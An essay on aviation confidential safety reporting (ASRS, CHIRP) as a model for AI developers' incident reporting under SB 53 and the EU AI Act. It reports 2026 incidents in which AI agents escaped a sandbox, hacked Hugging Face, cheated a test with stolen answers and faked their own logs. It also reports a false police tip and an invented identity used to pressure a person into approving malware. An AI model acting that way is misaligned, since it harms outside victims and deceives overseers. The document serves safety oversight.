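# Aviation confidential safety reporting as a model for AI developers

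## How ASRS and CHIRP began and what they do

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in the United States and the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP) in the United Kingdom collect reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers about mistakes, close calls and dangerous conditions. Specialists read the reports, remove anything that would identify who wrote them, and share the lessons with the industry. NASA has run ASRS since 1976, largely with money from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. CHIRP began in 1982 and is now an independent charity. Other industries have copied the arrangement, and some people now want a similar channel for workers at companies that develop artificial intelligence.

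### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 struck a mountaintop in Virginia while descending on instruments towards Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the crew had misunderstood an approach clearance, which is air traffic control's permission to fly a published path down towards the runway. Each segment of that path has its own minimum altitude, and the crew descended to 1,800 feet before they reached the segment where that was the minimum.

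The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, then learned that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place on the same approach six weeks before the crash, and had narrowly missed the mountain. According to Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, the other airline was United, the two misunderstandings were identical, and 92 people died on the TWA flight. When two trained crews misread a clearance in the same way within six weeks, the clearance and the procedure around it should be suspected at least as much as the crews.

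After landing, the United pilots told their company what had happened, and United sent a cautionary notice to all its pilots, according to an earlier NASA account that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes. No method existed for passing the notice to TWA or any other airline.

CHIRP's *History of the Aviation Programmes* gives a somewhat different account, in which the NTSB found several earlier near accidents with similar causes that nobody had reported through the formal systems of the time. In NASA's version, people spoke up but the information did not leave the company. Both accounts can be true, since telling an employer is not the same as telling a regulator. The difference matters for anyone designing a reporting channel, because fixing one of these problems would not fix the other.

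### From 1975 to the systems of today

The idea of a national system predated the crash. The timeline in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* goes back to the Second World War, when the industry and the military came to value voluntary incident reports, and to 1958, when hearings on the creation of the FAA raised the need for national incident data. After the crash, a government task force examined the FAA's safety work in April 1975, and in May the FAA started its own Aviation Safety Reporting Program.

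Eleven months later, on 15 April 1976, ASRS began work, with reports going to NASA instead of the FAA. The pilots' association AOPA recounts in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that the FAA had recognised that its power to punish would discourage people from reporting to it. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California designed ASRS to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. The FAA agreed to pay for it and to encourage people to use it, chiefly by waiving the penalty for certain violations when the person responsible had reported them.

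CHIRP followed in 1982, on the American model. The chief scientific officer and chief medical officer of the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK regulator, founded it with the commandant of the Royal Air Force Institute of Aviation Medicine. The programme began as a research project at the institute, in Farnborough, and its first newsletter, FEEDBACK, came out in December 1982.

CHIRP then grew one occupation at a time. Air traffic controllers joined in 1986, after several professional bodies had asked for it. The Guild of Air Pilots and Air Navigators reviewed the programme in 1994, amid growing concern about the causes of accidents. Technical failures now very rarely caused accidents, but the rate of accidents from human factors had hardly changed, so these made up a growing share of the total. Human factors are the ways that attention, fatigue, communication and working conditions affect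 what people do. The guild recommended a restructuring, and CHIRP later opened to licensed engineers and maintenance organisations (1997), general aviation, which is mostly private and light flying (1998–99), cabin crew (2001) and drone operators (2019). It has also run a maritime programme since 2003.

Other countries built similar systems. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, lists programmes in Canada (1985), Australia (1988), Brazil (1997), Japan (1999), Taiwan and South Korea (2000), China and Singapore (2004), Spain (2007) and South Africa (2013), and at the European Union's aviation safety agency (2015). France started one system in 2000 and a second in 2011. According to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021), twelve countries besides the United States had systems of this type by April 2021. ASRS helped found an international group of these programmes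 in the late 1980s. ICAO's standards now cover how member states set up voluntary incident reporting.

### Who reports, who reads, what comes out

Anyone with an interest in aviation safety may file a report with ASRS. In practice, most reporters (the people who file) work in the aviation system or fly in it. NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026), an issue of the ASRS newsletter, breaks down the 9,881 reports from April 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,965 of them, about half. General aviation pilots filed 1,579 and flight attendants 1,502. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers (who plan and follow flights from the ground) together filed 803, and military and other reporters filed the remaining 1,032.

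ASRS employs experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics as analysts. Two of them screen each report within five working days, looking first for anything urgent. If a report describes a correctable hazard, ASRS may send an alert message, a warning with identities removed, to an organisation with the authority to act on it, such as an airport or an FAA office. ASRS cannot order a correction. It had issued over 8,150 alert messages by April 2026, when NASA marked the system's fiftieth anniversary.

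Other reports reach people more slowly. Some go into a public database, where researchers, airlines and journalists can search them, and some appear as excerpts in CALLBACK, the monthly newsletter. ASRS staff also write studies on particular problems, such as the turbulence that one aircraft leaves in the path of another.

CHIRP takes reports from people in much the same occupations as ASRS does, but handles them more personally. According to CHIRP's *Sector* page on aviation, a small secretariat of specialists in aviation operations and human factors handles the reports and can call on outside experts. If the reporter agrees, the staff raise the matter with the organisation concerned and follow it through. CHIRP's *Improving safety in the air and at sea* lists this among the programme's main features. CHIRP then publishes the report and the replies in FEEDBACK. The cabin crew edition announced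 in the CAA's *CHIRP Cabin Crew FEEDBACK Edition 91* (2026) includes comments from operators, the CAA and CHIRP itself. Readers of such an edition can see a complaint about a rest facility or a roster alongside the airline's response.

### How many reports

At first, ASRS received about 400 reports a month. In 2023 it received 106,087, an average of 8,841 a month, which brought the total since 1976 to 2,068,784, according to the NASA briefing. According to the April 2026 anniversary issue, the total is now over 2.3 million and monthly intake generally exceeds 10,000, although the counts for February and April of that year were lower, at 8,846 and 9,881.

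Airlines forward most of these reports to NASA. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a filing to renew federal approval of the reporting forms, estimates the upper range for a year from intake up to September 2025. Its figures for ASRS add up to 126,000 reports, of which airlines forward 107,100, or 85 per cent. For these reports, the employee fills in the airline's own safety form and the airline sends selected parts to NASA electronically. Individuals submit about 18,900 reports directly, all but 240 of them through the website. The large numbers that people quote for ASRS therefore depend heavily on reporting programmes inside the airlines. An industry whose companies had no such programmes should probably expect a total closer to 18,900, even if it had as many workers.

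The number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. Intake fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020 because the pandemic had grounded much of the traffic. Several people may also report the same event, and analysts then combine their reports into one record. Hooey quotes Charles Billings, who helped develop the system, as saying that its value lay in careful study of the stories people tell. The counts also don't measure the system's success. NASA credits ASRS with a part in several changes to flying practice, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. But it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

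CHIRP is a far smaller operation than ASRS. CHIRP's aviation page shows that the air transport edition of its newsletter, FEEDBACK, had reached number 156 by November 2025, or between three and four issues a year since 1982. ASRS's newsletter, CALLBACK, has come out since 1979 and reached its 555th issue in April 2026. The comparison somewhat understates CHIRP's output, because CHIRP also publishes separate newsletters for cabin crew, general aviation and drones. ASRS has enough reports to look for patterns across thousands of flights, while a secretariat of CHIRP's size has to rely on individual cases. A new reporting channel for a young industry would be more like CHIRP in this respect, at least at first.

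### Confidential, voluntary, and for learning

In a confidential reporting system, only the channel operator (the body that receives, analyses and stores the reports) knows who wrote a report, whereas in an anonymous system nobody does. An ASRS analyst who does not understand a confidential report can call the reporter, and the answer goes into the record. Nobody can question an anonymous reporter unless the channel has some special means of reply. ASRS reports start out confidential and become anonymous when ASRS returns the part of the form with the name and address to the reporter. It keeps no copy, so from then on even ASRS cannot trace the report to a person. People often use the two terms interchangeably, and even the official wording is loose, since the ASRS form promises "complete reporter anonymity" a few lines away from a space for telephone numbers.

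Reporting is mandatory when the law requires a person or company to notify an authority of certain events, and voluntary when the reporter decides whether to report. A mandatory system can produce a fairly complete count of the events on its list, but it tends to miss events its designers did not foresee. Voluntary reports can reveal such events, but they cannot show how often something happens, because no one knows how many people saw it and did not report it. Aviation uses both kinds, and NASA presents ASRS reports as a complement to data from other monitoring.

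An accident causes harm, while a near miss causes none but could have under slightly different conditions. In one near miss described in NASA's June 2026 newsletter, the pilot of a small private aeroplane was close to take-off speed when a pickup truck came into view on the runway. The pilot had no room to stop and lifted off over it. An airport employee had let someone drive out to look for a hubcap. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not anything has happened yet. For example, pilots told ASRS that the LED lights set into a runway were bright enough to spoil their night vision just before touchdown. The airport tried several settings, asked pilots what they thought, and lowered the default.

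ASRS collects reports of near misses and hazards, which far outnumber accidents and which no investigator would otherwise hear of. It excludes accidents and crimes, and tells people on the form not to report them. It leaves accidents to investigators, who have legal powers and wreckage to examine.

The remaining distinction, between learning from a report and acting on a complaint, is the easiest to lose when people apply the model to another field. Someone who complains wants an authority to establish what happened and hold a person or company responsible. That requires evidence, a chance for the accused to answer, and usually names. ASRS does none of this. Its director, Hooey, told an audience in 2021 that it is neither a whistleblowing system nor an enforcement system, and that its purpose is to learn why something happened, not who did it. NASA does not verify the reports. As its *ASRS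 Database Online* explains, it passes the information to authorities who can investigate and decide whether to act. A mistaken or one-sided report can therefore still be useful if it gives someone a reason to check a runway or a chart.

CHIRP comes closer than ASRS to asking who was responsible. Its staff press organisations for answers on individual cases, and since 2021 its aviation programme has also accepted reports of bullying, harassment, discrimination and victimisation, which are hard to address without asking who did it. Even so, CHIRP describes its focus as the human factors that underlie a safety problem.

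AI developers can be compared to airlines before 1976, when each company learned mainly from its own failures. If a developer's staff find a hazard while training a model or after releasing it, the developer can warn its own people, as United warned its pilots, but another developer may still run into the same hazard without having heard of it.

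## Deciding who may report and what counts as reportable

A reporting channel for people at AI developers would need rules on what it accepts before it took its first report. ASRS accepts reports of near misses and hazards, but not of accidents or crimes.

### What the aviation systems accept and refuse

Hooey's list of typical ASRS subjects includes events such as near mid-air collisions, airspace violations and runway incursions (an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway without permission). It also includes ongoing conditions such as confusing airport signs, chart errors, ambiguous radio phrases and crews' over-reliance on automation. A pilot can therefore report a confusing sign before anyone has followed it onto the wrong taxiway. Reporters can also describe their own mistakes, even ones that broke a rule.

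US regulations define an aircraft accident mainly by its results. An event counts if someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged, between the time people board for a flight and the time they have all left. A pilot can usually tell at once whether an event meets that definition. ASRS refuses reports of accidents and crimes, but the NTSB investigates accidents and the Justice Department prosecutes crimes.

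Under the FAA's advisory circular on the programme, NASA passes information about accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, and information about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, without first removing names. A reporter who misjudges what the programme covers can therefore lose confidentiality, which is presumably why the warning on the ASRS form is in capital letters.

CHIRP takes safety concerns from people in the occupations it covers, but expects them to use their employer's or the regulator's reporting system first where they can. It is meant for people who want to protect their identity, who have a lesson that others could use, who find the ordinary procedures unsuitable or unavailable, or who have exhausted those procedures without getting the problem fixed. It does not accept anonymous reports, matters with no safety content, personality clashes, or disputes over industrial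 relations or terms of employment.

Some of these exclusions are hard to apply. A roster is a term of employment, but it also causes fatigue. The bullying and harassment reports CHIRP has taken since 2021 can look to an outsider much like personality clashes.

An AI reporting program would have good reason to copy CHIRP and advise people to go to their employer first, because the company can usually fix a hazard faster than any outsider. But the program should not require this. If six people know that a training run went wrong and one of them complains to a manager, the manager will have a good idea who the source is when an outside body asks the company about the same problem. Under ASRS, a pilot can report to NASA without telling the airline.

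### What the law makes AI companies report

Existing AI laws place reporting duties on companies, and most of these duties cover only problems far more harmful than a confusing sign. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first law of its kind in the United States. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act contain similar duties.

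| Law | Who must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovering the incident; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
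| New York, RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | Frontier developers | A new state office known as DIGIT | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred |
| European Union, AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; a voluntary Code of Practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

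In California the duty applies to a "critical safety incident", and the law recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves.)
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, through a model's help with weapons, its unsupervised crimes or cyberattacks, or its escape from control.
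- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first item on this list would not apply to the theft of even the most capable model's weights until somebody got hurt. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that New York and Illinois define the term in the same words, so the three states share any gaps in the definition.

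Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The summaries cover only dangers that the company has assessed.

The EU's list of harms is broader. A "serious incident" under the AI Act is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply, also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the Act's definition still covers only incidents that have caused harm. None of the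 three laws would require a company to report the equivalent of the United crew's narrow escape near Dulles.

### Testing the thresholds on the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during an internal test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

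Arnold and Llerena had already worked through the definition in July. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. They found each part of that clause uncertain. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but no information public at the time showed whether the agents had hidden their actions.

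Accounts differ on whether the law excludes the incident because it occurred during a test. The law's text excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, whereas KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, so Arnold and Llerena think this part of the clause is arguably satisfied. They think the hardest part to satisfy is the requirement that the incident show a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the actual damage was so far from mass injury.

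In late August the research organisation METR published an investigation which, Mission Local reports, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That makes deception much easier to argue. But even if the 15 days ran only from 21 July, when OpenAI announced its role, they ended on 5 August, about three weeks before METR published its findings. Arnold and Llerena object to the law because a company has to know whether its model deceived anyone before it can tell whether it must report, and finding that out is much of the reason for having reports.

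A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Broader reporting could overwhelm a small state office with trivial notices, but Arnold and Llerena argue that the range of reportable events should depend on how burdensome each report is. A duty to file a few lines can reasonably cover many kinds of event, while a duty to make a burdensome disclosure should cover few. SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved, so its threshold looks very high for such a short report.

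Two other incidents were less dramatic but involved much longer delays. On 18 July an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip landed in spam and never reached the police, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports that Anthropic detected the incident after 72 days. In the other case, OpenAI agents breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days later.

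Based on the public facts, neither incident seems to meet California's definition. Nobody suffered physical harm, and there is no sign that the models deceived their developers in the way the law describes. A discarded tip would not meet the EU definition either. The Medicare breach is harder to classify because it might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's code, but the victim was in Australia.

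Even a law that covered the Philadelphia tip would have done little to shorten the delay. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers an incident, and Anthropic didn't discover this one until late September. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), Anthropic told the police in early October, and they complained that detection and reporting had taken about two months. A shorter deadline would have saved days at most, because most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to report.

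Such delays also lead to lost evidence. A TechRadar contributor who sells security services points out that organisations typically keep their system logs for 90 days, so a victim who hears about a breach on day 84 has less than a week to save the records.

He also says four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) disclosed about 30 incidents between July and October. His own tally is over 80, though that is one person's count. About half of the disclosed cases reached someone outside the company, and many looked more like the Philadelphia tip than the break-in at Hugging Face. Hoefer describes one in which an Anthropic model, meant to fill in a practice form, filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, none of which the department processed.

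### The gaps GovAI found, and the repairs on offer

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance institute GovAI, gives the most systematic account of what is missing. It notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from outside researchers, government evaluators, companies that rogue agents had breached, and the developers' own announcements. Mandatory reporting revealed none of them, although several jurisdictions had it.

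The brief finds a second weakness in what happens after a report. OpenAI notified EU authorities about Hugging Face, though a company may notify out of caution, so this does not settle whether the EU duty applied. But the EU regime does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. EU regulators could therefore know about a failure that another company was about to repeat.

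Two of the seven recommendations in GovAI's brief concern what mandatory regimes should cover, namely near misses and what models do during training, evaluation and internal use. Most of the others concern how well incidents are handled after they are reported: independent investigation of serious cases, better means of tracing an agent to its developer, rules on which data developers must keep, and repair plans that someone checks. GovAI also suggests trying out a safe harbour for companies that report early and candidly.

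OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But OpenAI's definition of a serious incident was narrow, covering only conduct that could both get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face incident would qualify, but the Philadelphia tip and the visa applications would not, because the models used forms open to anyone.

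Newsom went further in September, directing state agencies to recommend how the law could cover what CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls "a range of loss-of-control incidents". In November, the panel he convened recommended widening incident reporting and shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These proposals need legislation. Voluntary federal guidance from October already includes near misses.

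If all of this became law, companies would report many more events. But the reports would still come from companies, which is the largest difference from ASRS.

### What companies know and what individuals know

Airlines forward 85 per cent of ASRS reports, but even these begin with an employee describing what he or she saw. An AI company's report to a regulator begins when somebody in the company decides that an event may meet a legal definition. Others then gather the facts, and the company submits an agreed account. Each process picks up things that the other misses.

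Only a company can establish some facts. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Nobody inside Hugging Face could have seen that the attacker was another company's test. OpenAI's records were needed to show that around 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. No single engineer would have noticed that by watching a screen. A company can also preserve logs, warn the victims and change the system, and it can face legal penalties if it stays silent.

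The Philadelphia tip shows the limits of relying on individuals to report problems. Apparently nobody at Anthropic noticed it for ten weeks, and people cannot use a confidential channel to report what they don't know about. In aviation, a pilot is normally present when a flight goes wrong. This limitation will probably grow as AI agents do more work with fewer people watching, so monitoring has to find such events before anyone can report them.

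Individuals, on the other hand, know about conditions before anything has happened, such as a test done in a hurry, an alarm that goes off so often that people ignore it, or two teams that each think the other is checking something. TechRadar's article describes a case in which Anthropic's test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner, while the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation. Two competent organisations had understood the same arrangement differently, much as the controller and the crew of TWA 514 had with the same clearance. A worried engineer on either side could have reported the confusion in a paragraph, weeks before there was an incident for a company to disclose.

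People inside also know what their employer did with earlier warnings. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Mission Local quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode AI who wants stricter laws, as saying that OpenAI seems to have carried on as usual despite red flags. OpenAI did not respond to the site's questions. An employee who saw the signs in May could have said what they were and what happened next, but it is impossible to know whether anyone would have used a confidential channel to do so.

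Making companies responsible for reporting can also discourage them from looking for risks. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and no rule sets what the assessment must contain, a company has an incentive to do a weak one or none. The person who had expected to run an omitted test might report the omission, even though the company probably would not.

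An individual's report can be incomplete, mistaken or biased by a grievance. A researcher may see an alarming result without knowing that another team has already dealt with it. ASRS can tolerate such errors because it doesn't assign blame, and an AI reporting channel could too if it didn't assign blame either.

GovAI wants the law to require companies to report near misses, while aviation learns of many through voluntary reports. A legal duty prevents a company from hiding an embarrassing near miss, but it needs a definition that lawyers can apply, and they will apply it narrowly. A voluntary channel doesn't penalise people for not reporting, so it can define "near miss" loosely and accept reports of anything that seems worrying. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, considers both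 mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour a combination.

A combination of mandatory and voluntary reporting seems right here too. The law could require companies to report near misses that are easy to recognise from the facts, such as an agent leaving its authorised environment. Vaguer near misses, and the conditions that lead to them, would suit a voluntary channel. A report to that channel should never count as the company's own required report, or companies would be tempted to use it for awkward matters to avoid consequences.

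### Who should be able to file

California already lets individuals report. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page of the state's reporting portal, invites members of the public as well as developers to report critical safety incidents confidentially, so an employee could use it. But SB 53 requires the form to collect the reasons the incident qualifies, so the same high threshold applies, and a researcher worried about a missing test would have no good reason to give. The state must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. SB 53 separately protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers, which is closer to whistleblowing than to ASRS.

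Eligibility to report through a new channel should depend on what people can observe, regardless of who employs them. The first group should include developers' staff, among them the engineers who run the computing systems and the security teams, who may see a training hazard before any safety researcher hears of it. It should also include contractors and outside evaluators. One of the two parties to the misunderstanding over Anthropic's test machines worked for another organization. The Associated Press reports another case, in which an Anthropic model being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, invented identities to press a real person into approving malicious software. Government testers may therefore also have something to report.

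Businesses that use AI agents can see what the agents did in their systems, while the developer may see only the instructions the agents sent. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the developer may see nothing. For this reason, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should extend along the whole chain of companies that deploy a model. They also criticise laws that use computing power to decide who is covered, because how dangerous an agent is depends on its autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it works.

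They are probably right about where deployment hazards will appear. But a channel open to every business with an AI agent would need analysts who understood hospitals, banks and warehouses as well as model training. CHIRP started with a few aviation occupations and added others over nearly four decades. An AI channel could likewise begin with developers, their contractors and their evaluators, and open to deployers once its staff had enough experience.

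### Sorting the reports

A screener would first ask whether a report describes a particular event or condition that could lead to harm. Many strongly held views don't describe one. For example, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 calling for slower development, according to Mission Local. They may be right, but the letter doesn't identify a hazard that an analyst could warn others about and later check had been fixed.

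The screener would then ask whether the matter belongs to someone with powers to investigate it. The aviation rule is hardest to copy here, because AI has no settled definition of an accident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found no consensus on the word "incident" as of July 2025, and uses it for both events that caused real-world harm and near misses. A workable rule for the channel might treat an event as an accident if anyone was injured, or if property, data or systems belonging to someone outside the company were damaged or broken into. The Hugging Face and Medicare portal cases would then be accidents. The Philadelphia tip would be a near miss, since it reached an outside website but misled nobody.

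AI also has no equivalent of the NTSB. When ASRS refuses an accident report, the NTSB is already sending an investigator. If an AI channel had refused a report about the Hugging Face breach and sent the reporter to the Office of Emergency Services, the reporter would have reached an office that considered the breach below its threshold. Before opening, the channel's operator would therefore need to agree with regulators on who would take the reports it refused. Reporters should also see the exclusions before entering their names, given what can happen to an aviation report that covers an excluded subject.

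The six reports below are invented. "Redirect" means the channel operator tells the reporter where to take the report and does not process it as a confidential one.

| Invented report | Decision | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **A skipped evaluation.** A tester says that a model went on sale before a planned test of its ability to help with biological weapons, because the results would have come after the launch date. | Accept | This is a deployment hazard, even if the model turns out to be harmless. No harm has occurred, so the company probably has no incident to report. If the company had publicly promised the test, it may also have broken the law, and the operator should tell the tester where to complain about that. |
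| **A monitor switched off during training.** An engineer turned off a monitoring tool to fix a fault and forgot to turn it on again for two days. | Accept | This is a training hazard and an honest mistake, much like a pilot's report of a missed checklist item. Other developers may have tools that are as easy to leave off. If someone had disabled the monitor to hide something, the report would belong with suspected wrongdoing. |
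| **A near miss in a test environment.** An agent got past one barrier that should have contained it, and a second barrier stopped it. | Accept, and read urgently | Nobody suffered harm, but the same weakness may exist elsewhere. The company should still make any report that the law requires. |
| **An accident with outside victims.** An agent deleted customer records at another business. | Redirect to the company's incident team and the responsible authority | The victims need to know, and an investigator needs names, logs and powers to demand them. The channel could still accept a separate report of a hazard that remains in place, provided that it leaves out the accident. |
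| **A suspected crime.** An employee believes that a colleague is selling access to a model's weights. | Redirect to the police or another competent authority, with advice to see a lawyer first | The channel cannot establish guilt, and a promise of confidentiality could shield an offender or mislead the reporter about how far the protection goes. |
| **A disagreement over policy.** A researcher thinks that the company should not sell its models to armed forces. | Refuse, with an explanation | The report describes no particular event or condition that an analyst could pass on for correction. If the researcher knows of a specific fault that makes a military use dangerous, that would be a new report, and the channel should accept it. |

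## Choosing who runs the channel and who pays for it

Whoever applies rules like these will read people's accounts of their own mistakes with the names attached. Many people will want to know who will read their reports before they write anything. The FAA faced this problem as soon as it started its programme in 1975.

### Why the FAA gave its programme away

The FAA's programme asked pilots, controllers and mechanics to describe their errors to the agency that could fine them or suspend the certificates they needed to work. On 15 August 1975, less than four months after starting the programme, the FAA signed an agreement for NASA to receive the reports instead, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the current rules.

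When the FAA announced the change, it argued that a third party would better protect the anonymity of the reporter and everyone else involved, and that more information would then come in. *ASRS*, a NASA paper written soon after the reporting system's 25th anniversary, describes the agency's role as that of an "honest broker". Even if the FAA never betrayed anyone, pilots could lose trust in it if they suspected that the people who read the reports worked alongside the people who suspended licences.

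NASA also had its own reason to want the job, since the reports would give its human factors researchers a steady supply of data on how people make mistakes. An operator that uses the reports in its own work has a reason to look after the system when money is short.

Unlike pilots, people at AI developers hold no licence that a regulator could suspend, so they are more likely to fear their employer, who can dismiss them or sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement. An AI channel would therefore need independence from the developers above all, rather than from the regulator as ASRS did. This makes some hosts that would have suited aviation look much less suitable for AI.

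### How the FAA and NASA share the work

The FAA provides money and limited immunity, which means it waives penalties for certain reported violations. NASA provides administration, goodwill and some funding, according to its briefing. The aviation community provides the reports and public support. A 1999 agreement between the two agencies, which replaced one from 1975, sets the terms.

NASA pays a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, to process the reports in Sunnyvale, California. The analysts have over 600 years of aviation experience between them and have flown more than 175,000 hours in over 90 types of aircraft. Retired captains make good analysts because they know how a confusing clearance sounds and no longer need a job from an airline. AI has no comparable group of retired experts. Most people who have left AI developers are in the middle of their careers, and many still own shares in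 a former employer or may want to go back.

Users also have a say in how NASA runs the system. Representatives of the aviation community helped develop ASRS from the beginning through an advisory committee, and NASA gives them much of the credit for persuading union members to use it. NASA met with the committee twice a year and showed members proposed policy changes before making them. The FAA and the NTSB also have seats on the committee, which can only advise.

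ASRS cannot order corrections, so its results depend on how others respond. In its first quarterly report, in 1976, NASA said that the FAA and others had responded to 108 of its alert bulletins and were taking action on 70. Linda Connell of NASA Ames writes in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that ASRS neither monitors nor demands corrective action, because even a subtle appearance of bias could make people less willing to report.

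This restraint works in aviation because the FAA has the power to act, and in its circular it undertakes to correct defects that the programme reveals, as necessary. No US agency has similar authority over how AI developers train and test their models. If an AI channel copied ASRS's restraint without a partner that had such power, the problems it recorded could go unfixed.

### What it costs to run

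The contract for processing ASRS reports costs about $3 million a year, according to NASA's 2025 filing. Labour accounts for $2.84 million of this, equipment and facilities for $100,000, and materials, software and publications for $60,000. The labour budget would cover roughly 15 to 20 people at $140,000 to $190,000 each. That fits the 600 years of experience if the typical analyst has worked for 30 to 40 years.

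ASRS costs about $24 a report, based on the 126,000 reports NASA allows for in a year. NASA also runs a similar system for railway workers at about the same total cost, but expects it to receive only 4,000 reports, or $750 each. The comparison is crude because most ASRS reports are copies forwarded by airlines, and many get no more than a quick screening. Still, it suggests that the main expense is keeping a team of specialists together, however many reports arrive.

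A channel for AI developers might receive a few hundred reports a year. It would probably still need a budget in the low millions, and more if it had to compete with the salaries developers pay.

### CHIRP's trustees and advisory boards

Because CHIRP is a charity, its trustees do not answer to a minister, as the managers of a government programme do. Charity law obliges them to pursue the charity's purposes even when a funder would prefer something else. Advisory boards of industry experts read the reports after staff have removed the identities, and help decide what CHIRP should say or ask.

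The boards let a handful of staff draw on far more knowledge than they have themselves. Board members also know whom to approach inside an airline or a regulator, which matters to an organisation that can only persuade. The risk is that a board member may recognise the event. British aviation is large enough that this is fairly unlikely for a report about, say, a fatigued crew. The most advanced AI models come from a few companies whose senior researchers often know one another, so an AI channel might have to choose board members for each report or rely on people who have left the industry.

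### Where their independence is weak

CHIRP's aviation programme depends on money from the CAA, much as ASRS depends on the FAA. Either regulator could therefore close the confidential channel, or let it shrink, without asking for a reporter's name. The FAA also sets the terms of the immunity that brings in many of ASRS's reports.

The FAA has a further conflict of interest because it runs most of America's air traffic control as well as regulating aviation. Reports about controllers' procedures or equipment are therefore often criticisms of the body that pays for ASRS. Of the 1,556 alerts NASA issued from 2014 to 2023, 296 (19 per cent) concerned air traffic control procedures, operations or equipment, according to its briefing. So FAA funding has not stopped ASRS from issuing alerts about the FAA, although we can't tell from these figures whether staff softened any of them.

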